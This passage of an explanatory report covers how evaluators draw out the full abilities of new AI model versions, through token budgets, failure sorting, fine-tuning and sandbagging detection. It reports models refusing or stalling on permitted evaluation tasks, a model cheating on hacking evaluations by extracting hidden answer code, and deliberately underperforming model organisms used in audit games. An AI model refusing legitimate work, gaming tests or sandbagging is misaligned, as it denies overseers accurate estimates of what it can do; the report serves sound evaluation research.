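where *B*₀ is a smaller budget and *g* is the gain from a tenfold increase. AISI gives the example of a model that scores 5% with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. The budget has grown 25-fold and the score by 25 points, so *g* is about 18. If the trend continued, the model would score about 48% with 500 million tokens. It can't continue for ever, since no score exceeds 100%, but a threshold at 40% would lie within reach of a patient attacker.

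The token budget has just as large an effect on time horizons. In July 2026, AISI estimated the length of hacking tasks that each model completes 80% of the time, a stricter standard than METR's 50%. One recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens to about 4 hours with 50 million. For models released over the previous year, the trend in horizons was about 60% steeper with the larger budget. Testing every version with the same small budget would have made progress look slower than it was.

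A fixed token budget cuts off the longest tasks first. For 78 hacking tasks and 211 software tasks, AISI compared the time a skilled human takes to the fewest tokens any agent needed. The tokens grew roughly as the human time raised to a power between 0.7 and 1, so a task ten times as long needed about five to ten times as many tokens. AISI's simulated attack on a company network would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

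A tester can use this relationship to spot a token budget that is too small. If the new version needs 2 million tokens for tasks that take a person an hour, it may need 10 to 20 million for tasks that take ten hours. With a limit of 5 million, it would then fail most of the long tasks even if it were able to do them. The estimate is rough because tasks of the same length vary widely in the tokens they need.

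Larger token budgets help more on some kinds of task than on others. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested six models on five benchmarks with a single ReAct-style scaffold, and added AISI's hacking data from an overlapping set of models. The table compares the usual budget for each benchmark with the largest they tried. The last column divides the gain by the base-10 logarithm of the increase in budget, which makes the benchmarks easier to compare.

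| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget (tokens) | Average gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (tasks in a computer terminal) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
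| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

TerminalBench scores had a small average gain, but the token budget rose by little more than a third, and relative to that increase the gain was almost as large as FrontierMath's. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because it comes from only twelve problems. All six models were still improving on TerminalBench at 10 million tokens, and all ten models tested on AISI's shorter hacking tasks were still improving at 50 million.

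HealthBench scores barely changed with longer runs. Its tasks gave the models no tools and no environment for testing answers, but the same was true of Humanity's Last Exam, where scores rose a good deal.

Stronger models often gain more from a larger token budget. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while later ones generally kept improving. An evaluator who keeps a limit of 1 million tokens because the old version levelled off there could therefore underestimate the new one.

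The budget can also include money for the model to spend. FrontierML, a benchmark from the company Induction Labs, gives agents $10, $50 or $200 to buy computing power and data for long tasks. According to EconoTimes' *Larger Budgets Lift Scores for Some AI Models* (2026), raising the budget from $10 to $50 lifted Claude Opus 5.5's score from 45.4 to 52.4, and a $200 budget took it to 58.8. That is about 3 points for each doubling of the budget, with no sign of levelling off. Kimi K3.1 Pro rose only from 25.5 at $10 to 29.6 at $200, or about 1 point per doubling. The gap between the two models therefore grew from 20 points at $10 to 29 points at $200.

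### One long run or several short ones

The tester can use the token budget for one long run or split it among several shorter ones. One long run lets the model build on what it has learned, while fresh starts help when the model tends to commit to a bad approach.

McFadyen and colleagues compared one run at the largest budget with ten smaller runs with the same total budget, and counted a task as solved if any run solved it. On Humanity's Last Exam, the average score rose from 41.7% with one run to 60.6% with ten. On TerminalBench it rose from 65.7% to 72.0%, and on FrontierMath only from 62.5% to 65.3%.

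Splitting a smaller total budget could lower scores. Ten short runs overtook one long run at about 219,000 total tokens on Humanity's Last Exam, but not until 5 to 10 million on TerminalBench, because each run needs enough tokens to make progress. Newer models also gained less from splitting. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten short runs than with one long one. A tester whose existing setup uses many short runs should therefore try fewer, longer ones on the new version.

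The tester also has to decide whether the model may submit more than one answer in a run, and whether the scaffold marks each answer as right or wrong. McFadyen and colleagues allowed repeated submissions in every run. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25.2 points with this feedback and 9.3 points without it. On SWE-Bench Pro, they added 16.0 points with feedback and 12.7 points without it.

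Such feedback is realistic in a hacking test but less so for advice on a biology experiment, where someone may learn only weeks later that the advice was wrong. In the runs without feedback, scores fell on most benchmarks when McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last submission instead of the best. On HealthBench, models often gave a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

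### When to stop raising the budget

One set of long runs gives the score for every smaller budget if the scaffold records how many tokens the model had used when it first solved each task. This works less well if the scaffold tells the model how much budget remains, because a model told it has a large budget may use its first million tokens differently from one told it has only a million.

McFadyen and colleagues measure how fast the score is still rising at the largest budget, *B*, from the gain in the last doubling:

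*g* = [*S*(*B*) − *S*(*B*/2)] / log₁₀ 2.

They call the remaining growth weak if *g* is below 1 percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. Since log₁₀ 2 is about 0.3, this means the last doubling added less than about 0.3 points. A model that scores 43% with 10 million tokens and 46% with 20 million has a *g* of about 10, so the tester should try a larger budget.

With few runs, the score can look flat by luck. In 100 runs, a single success during the last doubling adds 1 point and puts *g* at 3.3, so the rule is met only if there are no such successes. But even if the true rate of these late successes is 3%, there is about a 5% chance of seeing none in 100 runs. To rule out a gain of 0.3 points with the same confidence, a tester would need about 1,000 independent runs without a late success. Few teams can afford that for long tasks, so the tester should also look at how the runs ended.

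If many runs stopped at the token limit while the model was still making progress, the budget is too small, even if the last doubling added nothing. A burst of submissions just before the limit is another warning sign, because the model may be submitting unfinished work. METR saw no clear levelling-off for Opus 4.5 with Claude Code at 8 million tokens, so it tried 32 million. The time horizon barely changed, which was good evidence that the budget had not caused Claude Code's failure to beat ReAct.

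If most runs ended because the model stopped early or repeated itself, more tokens won't help unless something else changes. In McFadyen and colleagues' tests without feedback, more than 90% of runs on four of the five benchmarks ended with the model repeating the same answer, and only a few used up the budget. In such cases, the tester can try another scaffold, better feedback or a fresh copy of the model that starts from a summary of the work so far. Telling the model to use up its budget may produce only busywork.

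A score that levels off under one setup may rise under another. HealthBench scores hardly changed as single runs grew longer, but the share of tasks on which a model reached a good score rose from 50.1% with one run to 78.4% with ten. Some of that increase comes from picking the best of the ten answers after grading.

Putting these checks together gives a workable rule. The tester doubles the budget until one of three things happens:

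- The score crosses the capability threshold.
- The last doubling adds less than 0.3 points, few runs end at a limit, and a different scaffold or a split budget does no better.
- The budget exceeds anything the people of concern could spend.

The last condition is harder to meet than it sounds. With a limit of 50 million tokens, AISI's runs on hacking tasks cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, which almost any attacker could pay. At the average price, an evaluator could run 71 tasks five times each for about $3,550, a modest sum for a decision about releasing a major model.

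AISI discusses another way to choose a budget, based on Irregular's measure of *cost per success*, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. As the budget grows, cost per success tends to fall at first, because very short runs rarely succeed, and then to rise, because more money goes to attempts that fail anyway. Setting the budget where cost per success is lowest saves money, but it can miss part of what the model can do, as this invented example of 100 runs shows.

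| Budget (tokens) | Total cost | Successes | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | $100 | 5 | $20 |
| 10 million | $300 | 20 | $15 |
| 50 million | $1,000 | 28 | $36 |

Cost per success is lowest at 10 million tokens, but the largest budget produces eight more successes for an extra $700, or about $88 each. That amount would hardly deter an attacker who wants to break into one of those systems. Cost per success helps show how cheaply someone could use the model, but testers shouldn't use it to decide the most the model can do.

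Testers can free up tokens for longer runs by cutting unnecessary repeats. AISI's *Optimal stopping* introduces a program that stops repeating tasks once the estimated success rate is precise enough or has stopped changing. It saved 57–97% of planned runs in AISI's tests without affecting the score estimates, though the benchmarks AISI names are question sets and writing tasks, not long agent tasks. The program requires more data when the success rate is below 1%, since a rare success may be what testers are looking for. It can't detect whether each run was long enough, because a model that runs out of tokens every time will produce a stable score of zero.

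If money runs out while the score is still rising with the token budget, the final score is only a lower bound on what the model can do. The evaluator should then publish the score at each budget, along with the scaffold, the tools, the feedback given to the model, and the limits on turns and time.

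## Sorting failures into fixable faults and real limits

Even with a good prompt, a suitable scaffold and a large token budget, a new model version will fail some tasks. To find out why, the evaluator has to read the *transcripts*, which record what the model wrote, which tools it called and what the tools returned.

### METR's procedure

METR published guidelines for this work in March 2024. The evaluator starts with basic elicitation, runs the model on a set of development tasks, reads the failed runs and sorts the causes into three kinds.

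| Kind of failure | Examples | On development tasks | On the final test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious: has an easy fix that would work on nearly any task | The scaffold cuts off part of the instructions. The model refuses on ethical grounds. | Fix all of them | Fix the fault and rerun, correct it and let the run continue, or count the run as a success |
| Real: has no obvious fix | The model misunderstands a difficult technical idea. It can't make use of something it read earlier. | Try in good faith to fix them | Count as failures |
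| Trade-off: has an easy fix that may do harm on other tasks | The model checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens. The browsing tool misreads a website that needs its own special code. | Look for a fix that works generally, or decide to correct each case by hand | Count as failures after a serious attempt at a general fix, or correct by hand if that was the decision |

Telling the model to check less would save tokens on one task but let mistakes through on another. So METR doesn't treat over-careful checking as simply a spurious failure, even though the fix for any single task is obvious.

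Software bugs always count as spurious failures. Faults in the model's behaviour are harder to classify, and METR gives three properties that a spurious one should have: an attentive person with no expertise in the subject can spot and correct it, GPT-4 can be trained to identify it with high accuracy, and it recurs, mostly in the same direction. For example, a model that keeps waiting for approval from a user who isn't there has a spurious fault, whereas one that sometimes overestimates and sometimes underestimates how many tokens a plan will take has a real limitation, because no single instruction would correct both errors.

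The evaluator may stop tuning after dealing with every known spurious failure and every other major cause of failure. If new causes keep appearing, dealing with the five most important is enough. This keeps the work finite, but the evaluator may then stop while further repairs would still raise the score.

METR lists several warning signs that something is wrong with the test or the elicitation:

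- The new model is noticeably worse than earlier generations at basic agent skills, such as following instructions, using tools in the required format and making a reasonable attempt at the goal.
- The model fails many easy tasks. Its success rate should fall from near 100% on the easiest tasks to near zero on the hardest.
- Repeated attempts at one task get wildly different scores, such as 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of 10. The task may be ambiguous, or the software may sometimes crash.
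- The model does much better on the development tasks than on the final test, which suggests that the repairs suit only the development tasks.
- The score drops after the evaluator excludes or reruns some attempts. Repairing spurious failures should never lower a score, so METR treats a large drop as evidence of gaming.

A drop in basic skills matters most when evaluators are testing a successor to an earlier model. If the new model solves harder problems than its predecessor but can't fill in a tool's fields correctly, it probably needs a different scaffold, and its low score on long tasks shouldn't reassure evaluators.

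METR described its recommendations as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses". It had not yet run a full evaluation that followed them, or tested whether the three kinds of failure are distinct and respond to elicitation as expected.

The AI Security Institute's checklist for elicitation experiments requires a baseline, so that researchers can tell how much their changes added, and a pilot study, which can expose bugs before the expensive runs begin. Researchers must also detect and fix egregious failures, and report methods that didn't work. Reporting those methods saves colleagues from repeating them, and outsiders need the record to judge how likely it is that the best method scored highest by luck.

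### Refusals and other faults in the transcripts

UK AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, from October 2025, gives some of the clearest figures on how common such faults can be. The institute ran each of nine models ten times on each of 71 hacking tasks and examined all 6,390 transcripts. One model did almost nothing but refuse in about 30% of its attempts. It typically entered its refusals through the tool for submitting answers, which it called 60,000 times in 710 attempts. UK AISI concluded that it couldn't tell whether the model could solve the tasks it hadn't tried.

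Other models refused less openly. They made an initial attempt, then declared the task impossible, asked for more information or wrote instructions for the user to carry out. Three models called a tool in fewer than 75% of their messages, although the scaffold was designed for a tool call in every one. Two reasoning models hardly reasoned even when set to high effort.

How much refusals lower a score depends on how they are spread across tasks. UK AISI counted a task as solved if the model succeeded at least once in ten attempts. Suppose a model would solve each task 20% of the time if it always tried. It would solve 89% of the tasks (1 − 0.8¹⁰) at least once. If it refuses 30% of attempts at random, its success rate per attempt falls to 14% and the share of tasks solved falls to 78%. If it refuses every attempt at 30% of the tasks, the share falls to 62%, and more attempts won't help with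 the tasks it always refuses. The evaluator should therefore count refusals for each task as well as overall.

UK AISI didn't fix the faults and rerun the tests, so its study doesn't show how far the scores would have risen. The two newest models showed few signs of giving up in the transcripts it scanned for this, though 31% of one model's transcripts contained a warning about the developer's usage policy. Refusals have continued to interfere with more recent tests. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four models would sabotage safety research. They confirmed no sabotage, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a preview of Claude Opus 4.5 often refused the tasks, and those refusals don't show what the models would have done if they had taken part.

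Thousands of long transcripts are too many for anyone to read in full, so UK AISI read a sample of failed runs, searched all the transcripts for telltale phrases and message patterns, and had another model check a smaller number message by message. Checking 90 failed attempts for one kind of statement cost about £30. Simple counts were enough to expose the worst fault, because the refusing model's transcripts were unusually long and full of calls to a single tool. According to its list of publications, the institute has since released two tools for this work, Inspect Scout and Transect.

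### The o1 evaluations of 2024

When OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, evaluators had little experience running reasoning models as agents. METR found that o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini performed no better than the best public model it had tested, but it could not confidently set an upper bound on their abilities.

METR apparently had about ten days with the models. OpenAI's system card, the safety report published with them, gave METR's reasons for doubt. The models reasoned and planned well, a small amount of work on the scaffold had raised their scores substantially, and many of the remaining failures looked fixable. METR staff later said that the gains came from a few days of human effort, and that o1-preview's coding performance improved substantially after release, when others built better scaffolds for it.

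If a score rises quickly during a few days of repairs, and fixable faults are still holding it down when access ends, it is weak evidence of the most a model can do. METR's result was useful as a lower bound, but it couldn't support a claim that o1-preview was no more capable than earlier models.

Before the full o1 model came out in December, US AISI and UK AISI (2024), the American and British government institutes for AI safety, jointly tested an early version, which had trouble calling tools and formatting its output. Staff ran trial versions of the evaluations on development tasks, read the results, adjusted the prompts and environments, and ran the full set of evaluations. Some faults remained, so they returned to the development tasks, made more repairs and ran everything again.

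On Cybench, a set of 40 challenges from public hacking competitions, o1 solved 45% at least once in ten attempts, compared with 35% for the best comparison model. On the UK institute's own hacking tasks, o1 solved 79% of those rated as suitable for a technical non-expert, while the best comparison model solved 90%. At the next level, "cybersecurity apprentice", both solved 46%.

Doing worse than the other model on easier tasks but matching it on harder ones resembles METR's warning sign. Remaining tool faults could explain this pattern, but so could chance, since the UK set had only 47 tasks across all its levels. US AISI and UK AISI warned that a version of o1 better adapted to tools might score higher on many of the tests, and that users would probably find techniques the institutes had missed. They added that their error bars did not cover changes in agent design. They expected clearer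 conclusions from a longer evaluation with more resources and more scaffold designs.

METR also tested an early version of o1. METR's *Evaluation reports* dates the published report to 31 January 2025, eight weeks after OpenAI released the model.

### Access in 2025 and 2026

The European code that sets out commitments for AI developers treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations. Outside evaluators often get much less time, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). In 2025, outside evaluators had a week or less with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues note that some recent evaluations lasted longer and let evaluators see the model's reasoning, but say access was still inconsistent and usually lasted days rather than weeks.

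They argue that evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new methods, build a scaffold for the model or rerun failed tests. Evaluators need these steps to tell a spurious failure from a real one. An evaluator with five days may have time to notice that a model keeps formatting its commands wrongly, but not to fix the fault, find the next fault it masked and rerun the whole test.

Longer access delays the release. The developer may also keep changing the model during those 20 days, so the evaluators may finish testing a version that differs from the one the public gets. They would then need to repeat at least part of the test on the final version.

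Evaluators can also get more done in the same time if the developer gives them better access. For its test of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received the final model, a "railfree" version, the model's raw reasoning and a guide to setting up OpenAI's own scaffold. A working scaffold and a version that refuses less remove two common sources of spurious failures, and the raw reasoning can help evaluators tell whether a model misunderstood the task or chose to stop. Before METR's November 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI assured METR that it had shared any technique or internal tool known to improve performance drastically. METR did not independently verify this.

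Access has therefore become deeper in some evaluations, but there is little evidence that 20 business days has become normal. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes placing assessors inside AI companies, with access rights agreed before the review begins. That would make it harder for a company to restrict access when the assessors find something worrying, though neither side can foresee everything the assessors will need.

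### How much rests on judgement

In a hypothetical example, a model succeeds in 40 of 100 runs. A reader judges 42 of the 60 failures (70%) to be spurious. If half of those 42 can be fixed and the runs then succeed, the score rises by 21 points to 61%.

It is realistic to expect that about half of spurious failures can be fixed easily. METR staff said in late 2024 that their criteria for "spurious" were broad, and that with earlier models a small amount of effort had fixed about half of the issues they put in that category. This is also the most direct evidence on whether METR's categories work as intended, and it is mixed, because the guidelines define spurious failures as easy to fix and about half of them were not.

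With *k* successes in *n* runs, a share *s* of failures that look spurious and a share *f* of those that can be fixed, the repaired score is

[*k* + (*n* − *k*) × *s* × *f*] / *n*.

The table shows the result for the same 100 runs with different values of *s* and *f*.

| Failures judged spurious | One third fixable | Half fixable | Two thirds fixable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 46% | 49% | 52% |
| 50% | 50% | 55% | 60% |
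| 70% | 54% | 61% | 68% |
| 90% | 58% | 67% | 76% |

If the capability threshold were 60%, the developer's decision would depend on how someone had sorted the failures. Two careful readers could easily disagree about whether a model that stopped early could have continued or was unable to make progress, and so one might estimate the spurious share of failures at 50% and the other at 70%.

The calculation also assumes that every repaired run succeeds, which is generous. A model that no longer stops to ask for permission may still fail because the task is too hard. In the example, 40 of the 58 runs without a spurious fault succeeded, or 69%. If the 21 repaired runs succeed at the same rate, they add about 14 points instead of 21, and the score is about 54%. If the evaluator instead counts all 42 spurious failures as successes, which METR's guidelines permit, the score is 82%.

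Evaluators can measure much of this uncertainty. Two people can sort the same sample of failures without seeing each other's labels, and the evaluator can report how often they agreed. Fixing and rerunning a random sample of the spurious failures gives an estimate of how many can be fixed and how many of the repaired runs succeed. With 20 reruns the estimate would be rough, but it would replace guesses about both quantities.

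### Whether repairs inflate the score

An evaluator who repairs failures but accepts every success can only move the score upwards. Some successes may be due to luck, a leaked answer or a fault in the scoring program, and reading only failed runs won't reveal them. When METR reviewed failed runs for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it found seven problematic tasks, some of which were ambiguous or required tools that the model lacked. Excluding them raised the model's time horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. METR called this "a highly biased procedure" because it had investigated only failures.

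One defence is that a test for dangerous capabilities should estimate what a determined user could reach, and such a user would fix a broken tool or get past a refusal. This justifies repairs that the user could also make, but not hints that only someone who already knew the answer could supply. METR's categories are mostly consistent with this limit, since lacking a fact needed for one particular task counts as a real failure.

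Rerunning a repaired task is also much safer than counting the failed run as a success, because the model still has to solve the task. Counting the failed run as a success makes more sense when the fault came after the hard part, for example if the model found the hidden file but typed its contents in the wrong format.

The evaluator should also read successful runs. METR recommends stricter rules for discarding them, because a developer that wants a low score has a motive to call successes spurious. Evaluators should change a task and rerun it only if it has a clear bug, or if people now find it significantly easier than they did when METR first measured its difficulty. They should exclude a task as memorised only if they have specific evidence, such as long passages copied from a known solution, and not just because the score is surprisingly high.

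Successes have recently become at least as hard to judge as failures. In July 2026, UK AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its ReAct scaffold. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. When METR counted attempts that involved cheating as failures, as it usually does, it estimated the model's time horizon at about 11 hours. The estimate was 71 hours when METR discarded those attempts and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these figures robust, and relied partly on other benchmarks and the long-term trend to judge the model's ability.

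Inflation matters less for comparing two versions if the evaluator makes the same repairs for both. Removing the seven problematic tasks raised the time horizons of GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max by about 28% each, so the comparison between them hardly changed. But a 28% increase could still move a model across a fixed capability threshold.

UK AISI recommends publishing the results of checks like these along with the score. For the invented model, the evaluator would report 40% without repairs, the score after fixing and rerunning the faulty attempts, and 82% with every spurious failure counted as a success. The evaluator should also list each repair and the number of runs it affected, so that readers can exclude any repair they think is too generous.

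## Fine-tuning the model to reach what prompts miss

Some failures remain after the tester has fixed the prompt, the scaffold and the token budget. The model may still be capable of the task, because a prompt works only if somebody thinks of the right words, and it leaves the model's trained habits in place. Fine-tuning changes those habits directly. For each training example, the software calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the probability of a good answer, then adjusts all the weights to raise that probability. The tester has to supply good answers, or a way to recognise them, but doesn't need to know why the model wasn't giving them.

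In *supervised fine-tuning*, the tester collects questions with good answers, called demonstrations, and trains the model to produce those answers. In *reinforcement learning*, the model writes its own answers, a person or an automatic check scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. To find out how well a model can repair programs, a tester could use 100 repaired programs for supervised fine-tuning. For reinforcement learning, the tester would need only the broken programs and an automatic check on each repair.

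Reinforcement learning can draw out better answers than any the tester could write, but only if the model sometimes succeeds. If it succeeds once in 100,000 attempts, the chance of at least one success in 640 attempts is 1 − (1 − 0.00001)⁶⁴⁰, or about 0.6%. Training then almost certainly has nothing to reward, so the score stays flat, as it would if the model lacked the ability.

### Models with a known hidden ability

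Researchers can use password-locked models, which perform well only when the prompt contains a secret password, to check whether fine-tuning recovers an ability they know is there. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained a capable model to answer well when the prompt contained the password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They then tried to restore the good answers without the password, and compared the resulting score with the one the model got with the password.

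Greenblatt and colleagues used four main tasks: writing programs, solving competition mathematics problems, explaining faults in programs, and answering multiple-choice exam questions. On the three tasks with long answers, a single demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden ability, and 512 demonstrations were not much better than four. The multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred demonstrations. They suggest that long answers give the model more information and are harder to memorise. A choice among four options carries at most two bits, while a worked solution can run to hundreds of words.

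The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. When the researchers used answers from Llama-7B, a weaker model, the locked model improved beyond Llama's own level but often stayed far below its score with the password, however many answers they added. This is a particular problem when testing a new model version, because the old version's successful answers are an obvious source of demonstrations. Anthropic used such answers in its 2024 tests of Claude 3, and Greenblatt and colleagues say their result weakens the conclusions from such tests.

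The training carried over well to other questions. After 512 demonstrations from one branch of mathematics, the model usually did as well on the other branches as if the demonstrations had covered them all. When the researchers locked one model on both programming and mathematics, training it on either helped with the other, even if the two had different passwords. Transfer between exam subjects was less consistent. Training on a kind of problem that had not been used in the locking was not very effective.

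The researchers' main reinforcement learning method was to have the locked model answer 640 problems, train it on the best 64 answers, and repeat this 50 times. This recovered most of the hidden ability in programming and fault-finding. It worked much less well on mathematics, because the locked model was imitating a weak model that rarely solved the problems, which left few correct answers to reward. When the locked model wrote only random text, reinforcement learning recovered nothing.

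### Harder locks

Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues (2025), in *The Elicitation Game*, made password-locked models harder to unlock by adding *circuit breaking*, which trains a model so that its internal activity moves far from its original pattern whenever the password is missing. They then compared prompting, fine-tuning and *activation steering*, which adds a fixed change to the model's internal activity while it runs.

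On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the hidden ability of both the ordinary locked models and the circuit-broken ones, but steering did not. On a programming task, only fine-tuning recovered the ability of the circuit-broken model. Hofstätter and colleagues also found that combining methods helped, and recommended fine-tuning wherever evaluators can do it.

Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues tested both kinds of lock on two Mistral models in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026). The table gives the accuracy each method reached without the password. The figures for fine-tuning and noise are averages of five runs.

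| Method | Password-locked, base model | Password-locked, instruction-tuned | Circuit-broken, base model | Circuit-broken, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five worked examples in the prompt | 57.8% | 51.4% | 26.8% | 28.1% |
| Starting the model's reply for it | 57.0% | 50.3% | 60.8% | 25.4% |
| Adding random noise to the weights | 15.6% | 15.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Supervised fine-tuning of all weights | 28.2% | 17.8% | 58.4% | 29.4% |
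| Training adjustments to selected parts only | 52.3% | 51.6% | 57.1% | 39.2% |

On the password-locked models, putting five examples in the prompt worked far better than ordinary fine-tuning. This is compatible with Greenblatt's results, because the questions were multiple-choice and the researchers trained on few demonstrations, a combination that also did badly in 2024. Fine-tuning was also erratic, and for the first model in the table, the five runs had a spread of 17 points around the average. A tester who trains once on a handful of exam answers and sees no gain has therefore learned very little about what the model can do.

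The best method also differed between models that the researchers simply told to underperform. Five worked examples raised Qwen3-32B's score on general exam questions from 27% to 73%, while fine-tuning raised it to 64%. For Mistral-24B, five examples lowered the score from 24% to 16%, while fine-tuning raised it to 68%. Evaluators should try both methods on each new version, because a method that works on one model may not work on the next.

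The last row of the table shows Niyigaba and colleagues' own method. They compare the model's internal activity when it answers honestly and when it underperforms, find the components whose coordination with their neighbours drops most, and train small adjustments to only those components. The method beat the other training methods on three of the four locked models, and its results varied much less between runs.

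Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026), in *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, restored hidden abilities without any training by editing the internal activity of three small models at a single layer. The edit worked in 28 of 33 runs, and the median run recovered 96% of the lost accuracy. On circuit-broken models it failed at every layer, but a second method, which replays the activity that the password produces, restored the ability in full. Both methods require a record of the model answering honestly, which an evaluator may not have for an unfamiliar model.

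### How far a lock resembles an ordinary new version

Unlike a password-locked model, a new version that merely responds to different prompts wasn't trained to do badly. This makes it easier to test in one respect, because if its score fell because it answers too briefly or puts its code in the wrong format, a better instruction may be enough to restore it.

In other respects the real case may be harder. Greenblatt and colleagues trained the hidden ability into their models until it was strong, so it was easy to recover. An ability that a new version learned incidentally may be harder to bring out. Their locked models also imitated weaker models that at least attempted the task, which gave reinforcement learning something to reward. To test whether a lock added late in training is unusually easy to undo, they trained tiny models that were locked from the start. These needed two to four times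 as many demonstrations to unlock, though the number was still small.

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, place their locked models between a model that testers have failed to elicit and one that hides its ability on purpose. They also note that many recent reasoning models have their own style of reasoning, which training on another model's demonstrations could disrupt. A set of demonstrations can therefore go out of date between versions, just as a prompt can.

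The locks are good evidence that a little training can undo a learned habit of giving poor answers. Terseness or caution in a new version is a habit of this kind, so the finding probably applies there too. There is much less evidence about long agent tasks, where the model must make many good decisions in a row and a demonstration shows only one path.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Fine-tuning matters most for a model with published weights, since anyone can train it further. Before releasing the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI trained unreleased versions of it to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes this work. The researchers assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, who could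 train an existing model further but could not build one like it from scratch.

The researchers relied mainly on reinforcement learning. First they rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which cut refusals to nearly zero without lowering its scores on ordinary tests. For biology, they then trained it on specialist questions with a web browser. For hacking, they trained it in a computer terminal on 264 challenges from public competitions. They used a second set of challenges to decide when to stop, and kept the professional-level challenges for the final score. They also blocked websites that contained solutions.

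The main comparison was with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" capability threshold. In biology, a model crosses that threshold if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The researchers also tested the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

Training raised many of the biology scores substantially, partly because the model stopped refusing. On one set of long-form questions, the release version scored zero because it declined to answer, while the trained version exceeded the experts' baseline of about 20%. But the trained model beat o3 on only one of OpenAI's four biology tests, by one point. On four tests from SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, it did about as well as o3 on average. The trained model generally scored highest among the open-weight models, but on most tests another open model already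 matched or nearly matched the release version.

Training hardly changed the hacking scores. gpt-oss did slightly better on the professional challenges, but within the margin of error, and no version of it beat o3. In simulated networks, every model scored zero unless it got hints. The researchers also tried supervised fine-tuning on successful attempts by another OpenAI model, and let gpt-oss choose among several possible commands at each step. These additions raised scores by at most four points.

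According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model did not reach the High threshold in either field, even after this training. Since few attackers could match OpenAI's methods, the experiment is strong evidence about what that kind of training could add at the time, but it doesn't settle what the model can do.

The hacking result is one weak point. The model often misjudged how long its tools would take, dropped promising approaches or failed to use a tool correctly. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the failures to weak general agent skills. Some could equally be spurious failures that a better scaffold would fix, and they concede that their scaffold was basic. They also had no training examples of previously unknown flaws in real software.

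The researchers did not fine-tune the other open-weight models they compared with gpt-oss, so they probably overstated how much gpt-oss adds to what attackers already have. This errs on the side of caution. The comparison with o3 could err the other way, because scoring below o3 shows that gpt-oss is below High only if OpenAI's earlier tests drew out o3's full ability.

### Finding out whether a model is sandbagging

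Fine-tuning might also expose a model that sandbags, or underperforms on purpose. Taylor and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, tested this with a game. One team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, and gave confusing behaviors to one sandbagger and two of the three normal models. A second team had 160 person-hours to find the sandbaggers without training the models, then 80 more with training. The table shows the second team's estimates of the chance that each model was sandbagging.

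| Model | What it really was | Estimate without training | Estimate with training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagger that imitated a weaker model on most tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagger on hacking tasks only | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Normal, but overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Normal, but sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Normal, a small model padded with layers that did nothing | 95% | 95% |

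Without training, the team judged one of the five models correctly. It caught one sandbagger, Oak, but missed the other, Cedar, and wrongly suspected all three normal models. It recommended deploying only Cedar. With training, the team judged two correctly. It caught Cedar and cleared Maple, but missed Oak and still suspected the other two normal models. The team probably exaggerated its estimates, since the rules required at least 90% for a sandbagger and at most 50% for a normal model.

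Prompting misled the team most. The team tried a range of prompts on each model and expected the sandbaggers to gain the most, but many prompts, including some unrelated to the task, raised the normal models' scores as much or more. Reading transcripts didn't expose Cedar either, because it made mistakes that a weaker model really makes. A detector trained on the models' internal activity gave high readings for Cedar, but Baobab's double negatives also set it off, and the team didn't trust it enough to rely on it.

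Once the rules allowed training, the team fine-tuned models on one correct solution to a task and looked for a jump in their scores. This restored Cedar's ability on the tasks the team tried. The team ran out of time before it could train Yew or use a demonstration of a hacking task. Later analysis showed that one demonstration would have raised Oak's hacking score by about 35 points, which would probably have revealed that Oak was underperforming.

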